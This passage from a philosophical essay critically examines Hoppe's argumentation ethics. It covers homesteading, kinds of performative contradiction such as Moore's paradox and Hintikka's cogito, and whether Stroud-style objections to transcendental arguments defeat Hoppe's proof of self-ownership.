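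Next Hoppe asks how things could become private without a fight. His answer is homesteading, which has two conditions. First, people must acquire a thing by doing something with it, because anyone can announce a claim, and announcements alone cannot settle which of two rival claimants is right. If Ben clears and plants a field, everyone can see that he has been there and where his work stops. Second, Ben must be the first to use the field. If nobody has ever used it, he is not in conflict with anyone when he clears it. If Ann takes the field a year later without asking, she starts a conflict.

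Hoppe thinks step 11 follows for any rule that favours latecomers. If Ann argues that newcomers are entitled to part of every field, her rule would reopen the question of who owns what each time someone arrives. She is therefore recommending conflict while arguing, an activity whose purpose is to end conflict. Under the opposite rule, which Hoppe calls the "principle of prior possessions", all just possessions go back to a first user, directly or through voluntary transfers.

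In 1988 and 1989, Hoppe gave a different argument for homesteading. It has three parts and starts from survival, because people have to be alive to argue.

The first is that nobody could survive with a right to control only their own body, so people must have some way of acquiring things. Hoppe argued that if they cannot acquire things by being the first to work on them, they can only do so by declaring that they own them. But then somebody could declare that he owned another person's body, which the argument about bodies rules out. Hoppe accused Jean-Jacques Rousseau of endorsing ownership by decree for saying that the fruits of the earth belong to everyone and the earth to nobody, because this view gives people who never did anything with a field a say over it.

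The second part concerns consent. If latecomers had as good a claim as first users, then first users would need their permission before doing anything. Latecomers include great-grandchildren, whom nobody can ask. People who followed the rule consistently would starve while they waited, so Hoppe says that advocating the rule means advocating death, even though only a living person can advocate anything. He argued similarly against utilitarians, who judge rules by their results, that people need to know now what they may do and cannot wait to see how things turn out. David Ramsay Steele, another commentator in Liberty, thought this was a misunderstanding, because a utilitarian chooses a rule for the results he expects, much as a town installs clean water to prevent disease.

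In the third part, Hoppe says that only physical interference counts as invading someone's property. If Ben had a right to the value of his bakery as well as to the building and the ovens, Ann would wrong him by opening a better bakery across the street. Value depends on what other people want, so before doing anything Ann would have to ask everybody whether it would change how they valued their belongings. If Ben has a right only to the physical property, she doesn't have to ask, because she can see where his walls are.

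Hoppe argues for the same rule from two different premises. In the older texts he starts from what people need in order to be alive and arguing, and in the lecture from what they are trying to do when they argue. Showing that people can survive without homesteading would answer the first argument but not the second. Hoppe uses both to try to extend Ben's right over his body to his field, so how far the right reaches depends on whether either succeeds.

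### Who has to prove what

By step 12 Hoppe believes that the principle is beyond dispute and that people can argue only about whether someone has followed it. In the lecture he added rules of evidence. The current holder of a thing counts as its owner until somebody shows otherwise, so Rothbard's man who seizes a watch would have to prove that it had been his all along. A challenger who fails to prove his case must compensate the holder for the wasted time.

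Bodies are a special case because Hoppe thinks nobody can consistently claim to own another person's body. Each person is the first to control their own body. Ben moves his arm directly, while Ann can move it only by using her own body. The one exception he considered is a body part that was not there by nature. If Ben had stolen Ann's kidney and had it implanted, she could argue for getting it back, though the burden of proof would be on her.

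This makes the conclusion very demanding. A jailer has to show that the prisoner earlier violated someone's person or possessions, or let him go. A tax collector has to show that there is a debt or a rental contract. Hoppe says that no tax collector ever could, and that one who insists on payment anyway has staged a mock trial.

Hoppe calls the principle of prior possessions "an ultimate 'given'", and in Liberty he compared homesteading to the law of contradiction, as something people presuppose whenever they make a claim. Yet he reaches the principle at the end of a long chain of reasoning, and in the same reply he called his starting point, the a priori of argumentation, "axiomatic". Whether self-ownership is an axiom therefore depends on whether the term should apply to the principle or to the starting point.

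### What Hoppe says he has proved

Mises Wire presents the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that justifying something means justifying it with propositions. The second is that arguing presupposes property in one's body and the homesteading principle. The conclusion is that nobody can justify any departure from this ethic in argument.

Commentators in Liberty cited slavery and the Soviet labour camps against Hoppe's argument. He replied that it was an "impossibility proof" showing that such arrangements are impossible to justify. He thought citing slavery against it was like citing somebody who added one and one and got three.

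Steele thought Hoppe was trying to infer "I favor a libertarian ethic" from "I am saying something", and objected that it does not follow. Hoppe replied that his claim was instead that "I claim such and such to be valid" implies that the libertarian ethic "can be given an ultimate propositional justification", whatever people happen to favour. So Ann can be a sincere socialist all her life, and argue for socialism every day, without refuting him, because he claims only that she will never succeed in justifying it.

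Rasmussen raised a different objection under the heading "So What?". Even if Ann contradicts herself whenever she argues against Ben's rights, why should she stop? He gave the example of Thrasymachus, who holds in Plato's *Republic* that might makes right. If Thrasymachus is right, he has no reason to argue at all, or to give up his view when Socrates seems to have refuted him. Rasmussen thought that Hoppe needed a further premise, that people ought not to contradict themselves in this way, and that he could not derive it from facts alone.

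Hoppe answered that proving something is different from making people want to act on it, and that nobody expects other proofs to do both. People may ignore the proof that one and one make two, because they do not know it or do not care, and act as if they made three. He argued that this is not a defect in the proof. Even if he had proved that people ought to respect property, they could ignore that proposition too.

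Hoppe had gone further in the 1989 book, where he wrote that calling a principle just does not imply that people ought to act on it, any more than the concept of truth implies that they should always strive for truth. In his view, people who go on enforcing other norms after somebody has explained the proof to them are uninformed or dishonest, just like people who persist in a factual error.

In the lecture, Hoppe made the more demanding claim that arguing implies that "one ought to accept the consequences of its outcome", since otherwise there would be no point in arguing. If so, a tax collector who argues with a taxpayer and loses ought not to collect the money. But people take on this obligation by arguing, so a tax collector who sends a bill without discussing it has not taken it on.

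## What kind of contradiction does the denier commit?

Hoppe says that Ann contradicts herself when she tells Ben that he has no right to his body. But people can contradict themselves in several ways, some of which leave open whether what they said is true.

Suppose a father shouts at his children, "I am not shouting!" His shouting makes the claim false. If he shouts "People should never shout!", he is breaking his own rule, but he may well be right. If he shouts "I am shouting and I am not shouting!", his claim is false, and it would be false even if he whispered it.

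"I am shouting and I am not shouting" is a formal contradiction, which its form makes false no matter who says it or how. "I am not shouting" could be true, but the father makes it false by shouting it, so we can call it a self-falsifying denial. "People should never shout" may be true even while he shouts it, but he is badly placed to say so, and we can call this an embarrassing denial.

A performative contradiction is a conflict between what a speaker says and what the act of saying it requires or commits the speaker to. A denial that conflicts with a precondition, which the act requires, is self-falsifying, as when someone says that there are no speakers. A denial that conflicts only with a presupposition, which the act commits the speaker to, is embarrassing but may still be true, because the presupposition may be mistaken. So even if someone who denies a libertarian axiom commits a performative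 contradiction, that alone doesn't show that the denial is false.

### Seven sentences

We can tell these cases apart by asking whether a sentence could be true at all, whether it could be true while somebody is saying it, and whether the speaker could consistently believe it, knowing who they are and what they are doing.

| Sentence | Could it be true? | Could it be true while somebody is saying it? | Could the speaker consistently believe it? |
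|---|---|---|---|
| "Some contradiction is true" | No | No | No |
| "I do not exist" | Yes, in the sense that the speaker might not have existed | No | No |
| "No one ever says anything" | Yes | No | Not while speaking |
| "Reagan is dead", said by Reagan | Yes | No | Not if he knows that he is Reagan |
| "It is raining and I do not believe it" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "One should never argue about what people should do" | Yes | Yes | Yes, but arguing for it breaks it |
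| "You have no right to your body" | Yes, as far as logic goes | Disputed | Disputed |

A sentence that could not be true at all is a formal contradiction. A sentence that could be true, but not while somebody is saying it, is self-falsifying. If a sentence could be true even while somebody is saying it, saying it may embarrass the speaker but does not make it false. Hoppe and his critics disagree about which category fits Ann's sentence, the last one in the table.

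### Why Ann's sentence is not a formal contradiction

"Some contradiction is true" means that some statement and its denial are both true. A few logicians, such as Graham Priest, accept this, but in standard logic it is impossible, whether or not anyone ever speaks.

In his reply to his critics in Liberty, Hoppe compared homesteading to the law of contradiction and held that denials of both fail "in the same way". But a denial of the law of contradiction is false even when nobody utters it, while Ann's sentence need not be false when nobody utters it.

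Hoppe accepts that the denier does not commit a formal contradiction. The libertarian philosopher David Gordon, the most sympathetic commentator after Rothbard, explained in the same issue that Hoppe does not regard "People have libertarian rights" as a truth of logic, so its negation is not self-contradictory. Hoppe thinks the contradiction arises when somebody asserts the negation. In his reply, Hoppe adopted this account of performative contradiction and credited Gordon with it. In his 2016 lecture, he said similarly that a sceptic who denies that human beings speak refutes his words by his actions but does not contradict himself formally.

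Not all of Hoppe's defenders keep performative contradiction separate from logical inconsistency. Eabrasu (2009), in *A Reply to the Current Critiques Formulated Against Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics*, defines a performative contradiction as denying the conditions without which one's action would not take place. That definition does not depend on logical form. Yet Eabrasu also writes that people who do not accept self-ownership "will endorse a logically inconsistent axiom". If that were true, formal logic alone would refute their position, and Hoppe would not have needed to appeal to the act of arguing.

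### When saying it makes it false

The logician Jaakko Hintikka explained what is wrong with "I do not exist" in a 1962 article on Descartes, available in Portuguese as *Cogito, ergo sum* (Hintikka, 2021). He called a sentence *p* "existentially inconsistent" for a person to utter if "*p*, and that person exists" is inconsistent.

Hintikka's example was Charles de Gaulle, who liked to refer to himself in the third person. The sentence "De Gaulle does not exist" is fine, and Hintikka said he would understand a newspaper report that de Gaulle no longer existed. But if de Gaulle himself said so, nobody would know what to make of it, because "De Gaulle does not exist, and de Gaulle exists" is a contradiction. Since "I" always refers to the speaker, "I do not exist" has this problem whoever says it, and so the sentence itself can look faulty. Hintikka insisted that the sentence is fine and that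 the trouble comes from trying to assert it. Speakers normally want to be believed, and nobody can convince others that he does not exist by telling them so.

For this to work, the hearer has to know who is speaking. The same goes for Gordon's example, "Reagan is dead". When Gordon's piece appeared in November 1988, Reagan was president and could not have said this truly. But if he had lost his memory and read a false report of his own death, he could have believed it without any sense of paradox. Reagan died in 2004, so anyone alive can now say it truly.

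How does the speaking refute the speaker? Suppose two witnesses disagree about whether a traffic light was red or green. They cannot both be right, but their disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong. When a man says "No one ever says anything", we know that he is wrong because we have just heard him:

1. If no one ever said anything, this man would not have said what he just said.
2. He has just said it.
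3. So it is false that no one ever says anything.

This is an ordinary argument that depends on step 2, a fact about the world. A performative contradiction can refute a denial only by supplying a true statement that conflicts with it. David Ramsay Steele came close to saying so in Liberty. He was reluctant to call such a case a self-contradiction because, strictly speaking, only a proposition can contradict a proposition, and the speaker has not stated "I am saying something".

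Hintikka thought that Descartes did not deduce "I am" from "I think". Hamlet thinks a great many things, but it does not follow that Hamlet existed. If we assume that the thinker is a real person, we have assumed what Descartes wanted to show. Hintikka therefore compared Descartes's thinking to playing an instrument, and his certainty that he existed to the music that comes from it. When Descartes tries to persuade himself that he does not exist, the attempt defeats itself.

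Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, replied that the argument still involves an inference. He imagined the conversation taking place by telephone, so the hearer cannot see the speaker. The hearer knows that anything that makes an assertion exists, hears the man make one, and concludes that the man exists. Any other remark, such as "It's Tuesday", would prove his existence just as well, and "I do not exist" is peculiar only because it contradicts the hearer's conclusion. Hintikka (1989), in *The cartesian cogito, epistemic logic and neuroscience*, compared Descartes with Mark Twain, who declared that the rumours of his death were exaggerated. Hintikka accepted that Twain could have proved he was alive equally well with another remark.

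Mitton also described a case in which the refutation fails. An eccentric millionaire records himself reading his own will, beginning "Now that I do not exist". When his family plays the tape, the sentence seems to be true. We could reply that people assert things only when they speak, and the millionaire existed when he spoke. Mitton granted this, but he thought it showed that "I do not exist" always fails because of a general fact about speaking, namely that there must be a speaker at the time. A performative contradiction refutes a claim only if there is a general fact of this kind behind it.

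### When it may be true anyway

Philosophers call the absurdity of "It is raining and I do not believe it" Moore's paradox, after the English philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence can be true. If Ann is in a room without windows, it may be raining outside while she believes that the day is dry. The sentence would then be true even as she read it aloud from a card. But she can't consistently believe it, because she would have to believe that it is raining, which would make the second half false.

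The philosopher J. L. Mackie published a formal analysis of self-refutation in 1964, which Brandon (1982) explains in plain words in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. Mackie called shouting "I am not shouting" pragmatic self-refutation, because the way the speaker presents the claim conflicts with it. The speaker can avoid the conflict by writing the claim down. Mackie called "there are no truths" absolutely self-refuting, because if it were true there would be at least one truth, however anyone presented it. "John knows that John knows nothing" is also absolutely self-refuting, though John may well know nothing.

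Mackie's third kind, operational self-refutation, concerns what people commit themselves to by asserting something seriously. Take "I believe nothing":

1. Suppose that Ann coherently asserts "I believe nothing".
2. Anyone who coherently asserts something is also committed to asserting that they believe it.
3. So Ann is committed to "I believe that I believe nothing", and therefore to "I believe something".
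4. This conflicts with what she asserted in step 1.
5. So she cannot coherently assert "I believe nothing".

Ann cannot coherently say that she believes nothing, but the proof does not show that she believes anything. Step 2 is a rule about serious assertion, and she might have been lying or repeating words she did not understand.

Brandon used this to correct the legal philosopher John Finnis, who had claimed that operationally self-refuting propositions are inevitably false because they conflict with facts that come with asserting them. Brandon answered that such a proposition may be true. For example, Descartes is not thinking now, and he often was not thinking when he was alive. He could never coherently have asserted or thought that he was not thinking, but other people can coherently assert or think this about him.

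Gordon referred readers of *Liberty* to Roy Sorensen's book *Blindspots* (1988) for more on such puzzles. A blindspot, in Sorensen's sense, is roughly a consistent proposition that might be true but that a particular person cannot know, or cannot believe without fault. For example, Ben can know that it is raining and that Ann does not believe it, but Ann cannot know this herself.

### A false claim that Ann cannot deny

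A claim can be false even though a particular person cannot coherently deny it. Ann, for example, might consider the claim "If it is raining, I believe that it is raining". This claim rules out only the case in which it is raining and she does not believe it. It does not imply that she is a reliable judge of the weather.

1. To deny the claim, Ann has to say "It is raining and I do not believe that it is".
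2. That is Moore's sentence, which she cannot coherently assert.
3. So she cannot coherently deny that if it is raining, she believes that it is raining.
4. But she is in the room without windows, it is raining, and she believes that it is dry.
5. So the claim is false, although she cannot coherently deny it.

Ben can say "It is raining and Ann does not believe it", and tomorrow Ann can say "It was raining and I did not believe it". Only Ann cannot say it now, and that does not affect whether it is raining.

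For every truth that Ann doesn't believe, there is a false claim of the same form as the rain example, and she cannot coherently deny it. If being undeniable made a claim true, we could show, one truth at a time, that she believes every truth. Yet she can coherently deny that all these claims are true by admitting that there are truths she doesn't believe, although she can't coherently give an example.

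This undermines the general principle that what nobody can deny without contradiction is true, at least if embarrassing denials count as contradictions. It does not yet undermine Hoppe's argument. His defenders can answer that Ann's sentence about Ben is like "No one ever says anything" and unlike Moore's sentence, since she makes it false by arguing. But then they have to name the statement that her arguing makes true and explain how it conflicts with what she said.

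### Claims about what ought to be

A contradiction is harder to show when the denial is about what people should do or have a right to. Steele gave the example of a man who writes a book arguing that no one ever writes books, and is refuted by the book itself. If he instead argues that no one ever *should* write books, he acts against his own standards without refuting his claim. Steele remarked that this "happens all the time" and is not absurd.

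Steele removed even this inconsistency by supposing that the author thinks we should bring about a situation where no one writes books. Writing one more book might be an effective way to do that. Steele compared this to voting for Hitler in 1933, which was an effective way to bring about a situation where nobody voted.

To test whether a speaker's own conduct refutes a claim about what ought to be, we can write down what the conduct makes true and ask whether the claim could also be true. If somebody is writing a book, "no one ever writes books" is false, but "no one should write books" could still be true, because people often do what they should not. Steele explained the difference by saying that "no one ever says anything" denies that a whole class of actions takes place, and the speaker's own action belongs to that class. He could not see how to extract any such factual statement from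 "I favor a non-libertarian ethic".

The economist David Friedman gave the example "One should never argue about what people should do". Anyone who argues for this claim does what it forbids, but Friedman wrote that this "tells us nothing at all about whether it is true or false". He imagined someone who at first did not believe the claim but constructed a valid argument for it, and who would presumably stop speaking once he had convinced himself. He could then consistently believe the claim and live by it in silence. If he kept arguing, he would be like a smoker who tells his friends that nobody should smoke. We might think less of him, but we would need other grounds for thinking he was wrong.

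Promises are the best counterexample to Steele's test. If Ben says "I promise to pay you back, and by saying so I take on no obligation", his own promise seems to make him wrong. Here, speaking does appear to make it true that someone ought to do something. If arguing were like promising, Ann would take on a duty to leave Ben alone by arguing with him, and any denial of that duty would be false while they talked.

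But a promise binds people only because they ought to keep promises, and Hoppe would need a similar "ought" claim about arguing. People who make promises also usually know that they are taking on an obligation, whereas Ann has said that she is taking on none. And Ben would get his right from Ann's decision to talk to him, while Hoppe thinks he had it before she spoke.

### Where Ann's sentence belongs

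Hoppe's own example of a denial that fails is "people are, and always shall be indifferent towards doing things". As Steele points out, Hoppe uses "indifferent" so that nobody can do anything to which they are indifferent, and he counts speaking as doing something. The denial is therefore self-falsifying, because the act of speaking makes it true that somebody was not indifferent, which conflicts with what the speaker said.

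Steele then argued that if speech presupposed a libertarian ethic in the same sense, every society in which people speak would be libertarian. This objection fails for the same reason as the examples of slavery, because Hoppe never claimed that everyone respects libertarian rights. But Steele's comparison does show that, although we can see why nobody speaks while indifferent to speaking, we still need an explanation of why nobody could argue with Ben unless Ben had a right to his body.

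Dominiak (2023), in *Argumentation Ethics, Self-Ownership, and Hohfeldian Analysis of Rights*, maintains that denying an opponent's right presupposes that right, because the right makes the denial possible. Eabrasu compares a denial of self-ownership to "I am not alive", arguing that a person must be both alive and a "non-coerced self-owner" to make the denial. Being alive is necessary, but a prisoner under threat can still deny that he owns himself, perhaps because his captors told him to. Eabrasu could reply that the prisoner is reciting, not arguing. That may be true of someone who reads out a statement, but it is less convincing about a prisoner who has thought the matter over and sincerely defends slavery to another prisoner.

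Hintikka offers a closer parallel, because he discussed the second person as well as the first. Telling somebody "You do not exist" is usually absurd, since if it were true there would be nobody to tell. "Ben does not exist, and Ann is arguing with Ben" is a contradiction once we assume that arguing with somebody takes two people. "Ben has no right to his body, and Ann is arguing with Ben" is not a contradiction on its face. To make it one, we must add that people can argue only with those who have a right to their bodies, which is what Hoppe was trying to prove.

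Brandon found the same gap in Finnis's work. Finnis wanted to show that nobody can coherently deny that truth is a good worth pursuing. Brandon gave a general proof that if every assertion entails a particular claim, nobody can coherently assert its denial. The proof works for "I exist" and "I am using a language". It would also work for the goodness of truth if every assertion entailed that truth is good, but Brandon found no reason to think so. He accepted that serious speakers think some truths matter, because they think what they are saying is worth saying. But he thought this fell far short of Finnis's conclusion, because a person can care whether one proposition is true without caring about the rest.

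Hoppe's language often fits the embarrassing kind of denial better. He writes that people who argue "presuppose" and "implicitly" accept each other's rights, which describes what they are committed to. Suppose he is right, and Ann, by arguing that Ben has no right to his body, commits herself to his having one. She can become consistent by giving up either claim, and her inconsistency does not show which one she should give up. She might withdraw her denial, as Hoppe would like, or she might keep it and say she had treated Ben as if he owned himself only out of politeness.

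Gordon saw that Hoppe needed more than the contradiction. He wrote that people who conclude only that those who deny libertarian rights ought to "shut up" have missed most of the argument, and that the deniers' silence would not show that anyone has such rights. He thought the argument rested mainly on Hoppe's premises about truth claims and about what arguing implies. Ann can deny Ben's right without contradicting herself unless arguing implies libertarian rights, and if it does, she is wrong about Ben whether or not she says anything to him.

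## Does being undeniable make a claim true?

If nobody can argue with a person who has no right to his body, then Ann is wrong about Ben. Hoppe needs a reason to believe that nobody can, and the fact that Ann would look inconsistent if she denied it isn't such a reason. He looks for one in a transcendental argument, which infers what must be true from something the doubter is already doing.

### The form of the argument

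Kant gave the standard example in the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), in reply to someone who is sure of his own thoughts but doubts that anything exists outside his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, Kant began with a premise this doubter accepts, that his experiences come in an order. He knows, for example, that a pain came after a pleasure. Kant argued that to know this he must be aware of something that lasted from one to the other. It can't be one of his sensations, because they come and go, or a permanent self, because he never finds one when he looks inward. So it must be something outside him.

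Many later arguments have the same form:

1. Y happens.
2. Y could not happen unless X were the case.
3. So X is the case.

The argument is valid and the doubter accepts premise 1, so the difficulty is nearly always in premise 2. Observation can't support premise 2, because most doubters of this kind distrust observation. If premise 2 is true only because of what its words mean, it is unlikely to lead to a substantive conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*. So it usually has to be what Kant called synthetic a priori, meaning that it tells us something about the world but can be known without relying on observation.

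Steps 1 to 3 are a deduction, although Hoppe told followers of Popper that his argument was not deductive. A Popperian can still ask why we should believe premise 2. Premise 1 is unusual because opponents make it true by opposing the argument.

In these terms, Rasmussen's two conditions in Liberty are that Y-ing is unavoidable and that "No Y-ing is possible unless X is the case" is true. He also saw that if he argued against Hoppe's version, Hoppe could reply that by arguing he had conceded the point. Rasmussen answered that nobody should accept on faith that arguing requires rights, which was the claim he wanted to examine. His own arguing would concede rights only if that claim were true.

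Hoppe's argument looks like this in the standard form:

1. People argue with one another.
2. They could not argue unless every person had a right to his or her body and to what he or she had justly acquired.
3. So every person has these rights.

Nobody disputes premise 1, though Rasmussen doubted that arguing is unavoidable. He also found no proof of premise 2, and asked why arguing would require everybody to control their bodies, when one person or a small elite might be enough.

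### Stroud's objection

In 1968 Barry Stroud, a philosopher at Berkeley, published an article that convinced most of his colleagues that arguments of this form cannot tell us what the world is like. He started with claims that such arguments seem able to establish. For example, "There is some language" is more secure than "There are English sentences", because anyone who denies it, in any language, is using one. Stroud called such claims the "privileged class" (quoted in de Sá Pereira 2022, *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty*). A claim belongs to this class if it must be true for anyone to say anything.

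A claim in the privileged class doesn't have to be a necessary truth, one that could not have been false. The claim that language exists, for example, was once false and will probably be false again. If self-ownership were in the class, it would be true given that people talk, but Hoppe would need a further argument to show that it could not have been false.

Hoppe answered a related worry in Liberty by pointing out that a mathematical proof does not hold only while somebody is proving it. He is right about proofs, and if arguing does require rights, then it always requires them. But it doesn't follow that people have rights when they aren't arguing, just as a proof that fire needs oxygen doesn't show that there is oxygen where nothing is burning.

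Stroud then asked how anybody could prove that a more interesting claim belongs to the class. Suppose a philosopher says that we could not talk meaningfully unless there were other minds. Stroud thought that a sceptic can always reply that it would be enough if we believed in other minds, or if it looked to us as though there were some. Ehring, in *Transcendental Arguments*, distinguishes two versions of the strategy that Stroud attacked. One starts from our whole way of thinking about the world and the other from the doubter's act of asserting something. The speech-act version is very close to Hoppe's argument, and Stroud's objection turns it into this:

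1. People argue with one another.
2. They could not argue unless they believed that every person had certain rights.
3. So they believe that every person has these rights.

Hoppe's statements about arguers support this version at best. In the lecture he wrote that his argument points out to the sceptic "what even he must, and in fact does accept as an ultimate truth". He also wrote that people who argue must recognise and respect the boundaries of one another's bodies. Both statements are about what people accept and recognise. Tibor Machan, a libertarian philosopher who favoured an ethics based on human nature, had already objected in Liberty that the fact that people assert things does not show that asserting them has ethical value. It shows only that they treat it as having value, "perhaps quite mistakenly".

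Stroud's reply fails in some cases. Suppose a sceptic says that Descartes need not exist in order to think, but only believe that he exists. Only someone who exists can believe anything, so if Descartes believes that he exists, he is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats "I think, therefore I am" as a transcendental argument that Stroud's objection does not defeat. We can test any other claim by asking whether someone could believe it and be mistaken. As far as anybody has shown, Ann could believe that Ben has a right to his body and be mistaken.

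A defender might reply that some things become true because enough people believe them. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, and perhaps Ben has a right because everyone who talks to him treats him as having one. But this reply contradicts Hoppe's view that slavery violates the slave's rights whatever his society thinks. If rights depended on recognition, a slave whose whole society saw him as a thing would have no rights.

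### How a verification principle would fill the gap

Stroud thought that philosophers who got from belief to truth had relied on a hidden premise. His main example was an argument by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1959 revived Kant's method in his book *Individuals*. Stroud reconstructed it in six steps:

1. We think of the world as containing objects in a single space and time.
2. We can think this way only if we can sometimes recognise an object as one that we came across before.
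3. We can do that only if we have criteria for telling when it is the same object.
4. If we know that our best criteria have been met, we know that objects go on existing while nobody perceives them.
5. We sometimes know that our best criteria have been met.
6. So objects go on existing while nobody perceives them.

Suppose you leave an umbrella in the hall and find one exactly like it there an hour later. By our best criteria it is the same umbrella. A sceptic can accept steps 1 to 3 and still say that it may be a perfect replacement, and that we may make this mistake every time. Step 4 rules this out. Stroud regarded step 4 as a version of the verification principle, the view that a statement has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true.

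With this principle, we no longer need a transcendental argument. The sceptic says we can never know whether the umbrella exists while nobody is looking. If the statement that it does has meaning, the principle implies that we can find out, so the sceptic is wrong. Stroud concluded that the argument shows only what we must believe unless we add the principle, which makes the rest of the argument superfluous. He thought idealism, the view that the world is as we have to think it, would also make the rest superfluous.

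Hoppe would gain little from either. The verification principle implies that if "Ben has a right to his body" has meaning, we can find out whether he has the right. The answer might be no. A sceptic might also accept the principle and deny that the sentence has meaning. As Ehring explains, Stroud noticed that someone could conclude that talk about unperceived objects makes no sense to us, which is a more radical scepticism than the one we started with. Supporters of the principle often said the same about ethics.

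de Sá Pereira thinks that Stroud misread Strawson, whose argument in 1959 did not depend on any theory of meaning. But he agrees that one of Stroud's objections is serious, the one that grants us the belief and asks how we get from there to knowledge. Hoppe has to answer it even if Strawson never needed the verification principle.

### Settling for belief

One response is to be satisfied with less. Stroud himself came to think that "modest" transcendental arguments, which show only that we must believe something, were worth having. His reasoning resembles the puzzle about "It is raining and I do not believe it":

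1. Suppose that nobody can think at all without believing *p*.
2. Someone judges that *p* is false.
3. Judging is thinking, so this person believes *p*.
4. So this person believes *p* while judging that it is false, which nobody can do consistently.

Stroud called such a belief invulnerable. We can't coherently give it up, and we can't judge other people mistaken in holding it, because to make that judgment we would have to hold it ourselves. He did not think this made the belief true. According to Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, Stroud spoke of a "metaphysical dissatisfaction", because we can never detach ourselves enough from an invulnerable belief to reach a verdict on it.

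A libertarian might welcome even this conclusion. It would be remarkable if nobody could coherently reject self-ownership, and that is close to what Hoppe calls his impossibility proof. But step 1 is about a belief that people cannot lack, and Ann says she lacks this one. Hoppe answers that she accepts it implicitly. If he means that she acts as though she believed it, that is weaker than believing it. The customer who haggles over a stolen bicycle acts as though the seller owns it, but may know that it is stolen. So Hoppe's evidence doesn't establish even Stroud's modest conclusion, which was about what people must believe.

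The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the possibility that we can't do without some beliefs only because our minds are limited. A creature that could not imagine empty space would find it incoherent to deny that every place is full, but this would show something about its mind rather than about space.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a use for modest arguments that avoids some of these problems. Suppose a sceptic complains that our belief in other minds rests on a poor analogy, since each of us has just one mind to generalise from. We could reply that nobody would come to think of himself as having a mind unless other people already appeared to him as persons. The belief then does not depend on the analogy, so our ordinary standards justify it even though it may be false. This is a good reply to a complaint about how we came by a belief, but Hoppe's critics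 mostly doubt that arguers need the belief he defends.

Other philosophers thought that Stroud had mistaken the purpose of transcendental arguments. Peter Hacker pointed out that the traditional sceptic makes two claims, that he knows his own experiences and that he doesn't know the outside world. On this view, a transcendental argument should show that he can't know his own experiences without knowing the outside world. Richard Rorty developed a version of this idea, though Ehring argues that Rorty's version also needs the verification principle.

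An argument like Hoppe's may work against some of his opponents. If Ann insists that Ben has no right to stop her from speaking, and gives no reason to treat the two of them differently, she can hardly claim a right to stop him. But the argument doesn't work against an opponent who claims no rights for herself. David Friedman described such a view in Liberty, on which nobody has any rights and everyone may coerce others when they can get away with it. Under this ethic, many people still defend themselves well enough to control much of their own time, and they can use some of it to argue.

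### Schüz's defence of ambitious arguments

Simon Schüz, a German philosopher, thinks that Stroud's colleagues gave up too easily. Even if Strawson's argument and a few others fail, another might succeed. To dismiss all such arguments in advance, Stroud needs a reason to believe that "we believe it" can always replace "it is true". Schüz finds that the obvious candidates for that reason don't work.

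Believing something does not make it so, but ambitious arguments infer that there are other minds from the possibility of something else, such as speech, not from our belief in them. Stroud could say that, for any supposed condition of thought, it seems possible that we believe in it and are wrong. His opponents could reply that this does not seem possible in their favourite case, and then both sides would only be reporting their intuitions. Or Stroud could say that the world is independent of our minds, so we cannot discover by thinking alone how it must be. But this would itself be a claim about how the world must be, and he would have discovered it by thinking.

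Schüz concludes that Stroud's objection rests on our concept of objectivity, which requires us, when we credit people with beliefs about the world, to treat the truth of those beliefs as independent of their being held. This is a claim about how we must think, so Stroud is relying on a modest transcendental argument. According to Schüz, Stroud can hold this consistently only if he separates ordinary truths about the world from "transcendental" ones that make up our standard of objectivity, and his objection applies only to the ordinary ones.

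Schüz explains the idea with Wittgenstein's example of the standard metre in Paris, the bar that once defined the length. We could check a ruler against the bar and find it too short, but we couldn't check the bar itself, because it defined what counted as too short. Schüz thinks we similarly can't ask whether a belief meets the standard of objectivity if that belief helps to set the standard.

This is a respectable defence of the method, and Stroud's position has another weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he accepts that we can find necessary connections between one way of thinking and another, but not between our thinking and the world. He doesn't explain why the first should be so much easier, so I don't think Stroud has shown that no ambitious argument could work.

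That helps Hoppe only if self-ownership is part of our standard of objectivity, and there is little sign that it is. Ann can say that Ben has no right to his body, that this is so whatever anyone thinks, and that Hoppe has made an objective mistake about it. She distinguishes truth from opinion as well as he does. Even an ambitious argument that succeeds may establish very little. De Sá Pereira defends Kant's proof of an outside world and concludes from it that something independent of our minds exists, though we don't know what it is like in itself. Hoppe's conclusion is much more specific, since it covers the ownership of kidneys and fields.

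### Judging in silence

Rasmussen's other condition was that the activity must be unavoidable. He pointed to people who never justify their beliefs. He also noted that people seem to know some things just by looking, and that they can see that a whole is greater than one of its parts without anyone giving them reasons.

Whether people can avoid arguing matters less than it seems to for the truth of Hoppe's conclusion. Suppose he were right that nobody could argue unless every person had certain rights. Then a single argument between two people would show that everyone has those rights, including people who never argue. They would still be wrong to deny their neighbours' rights. Their silence would only prevent Hoppe from refuting them by pointing to what they were doing.

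But Hoppe's only proof that arguing requires rights is the contradiction that opponents commit when they argue, so an opponent who does not argue is a problem for him. Suppose Ann listens to Ben, goes home, and decides, without telling anyone, that he has no right to his body. The thought "I do not exist" would defeat itself, because she has to exist to think it. Her judgment about Ben doesn't seem to defeat itself, since she is no longer dealing with him.

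Hoppe's replies to people who refuse to argue do not cover this case, because they concern how others should treat such people, not whether those people's beliefs are true. Somebody who refuses to discuss the weather may still be right that it will rain. The replies also do not fit Ann, who enjoys arguing but has formed this one opinion on her own.

The lecture also addresses "private truths". Some critics had objected that Hoppe's ethic holds only while people are arguing, and only for those people. Hoppe replied that by the same reasoning their objection would be true only while they were stating it, and if they were talking to themselves it would be true only for them, so nobody else would have reason to pay attention. This is a fair reply to somebody who believes in truths that hold only for one person. But Ann thinks her conclusion is true for everybody and has kept it to herself, as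 people do with most of what they believe about their friends.

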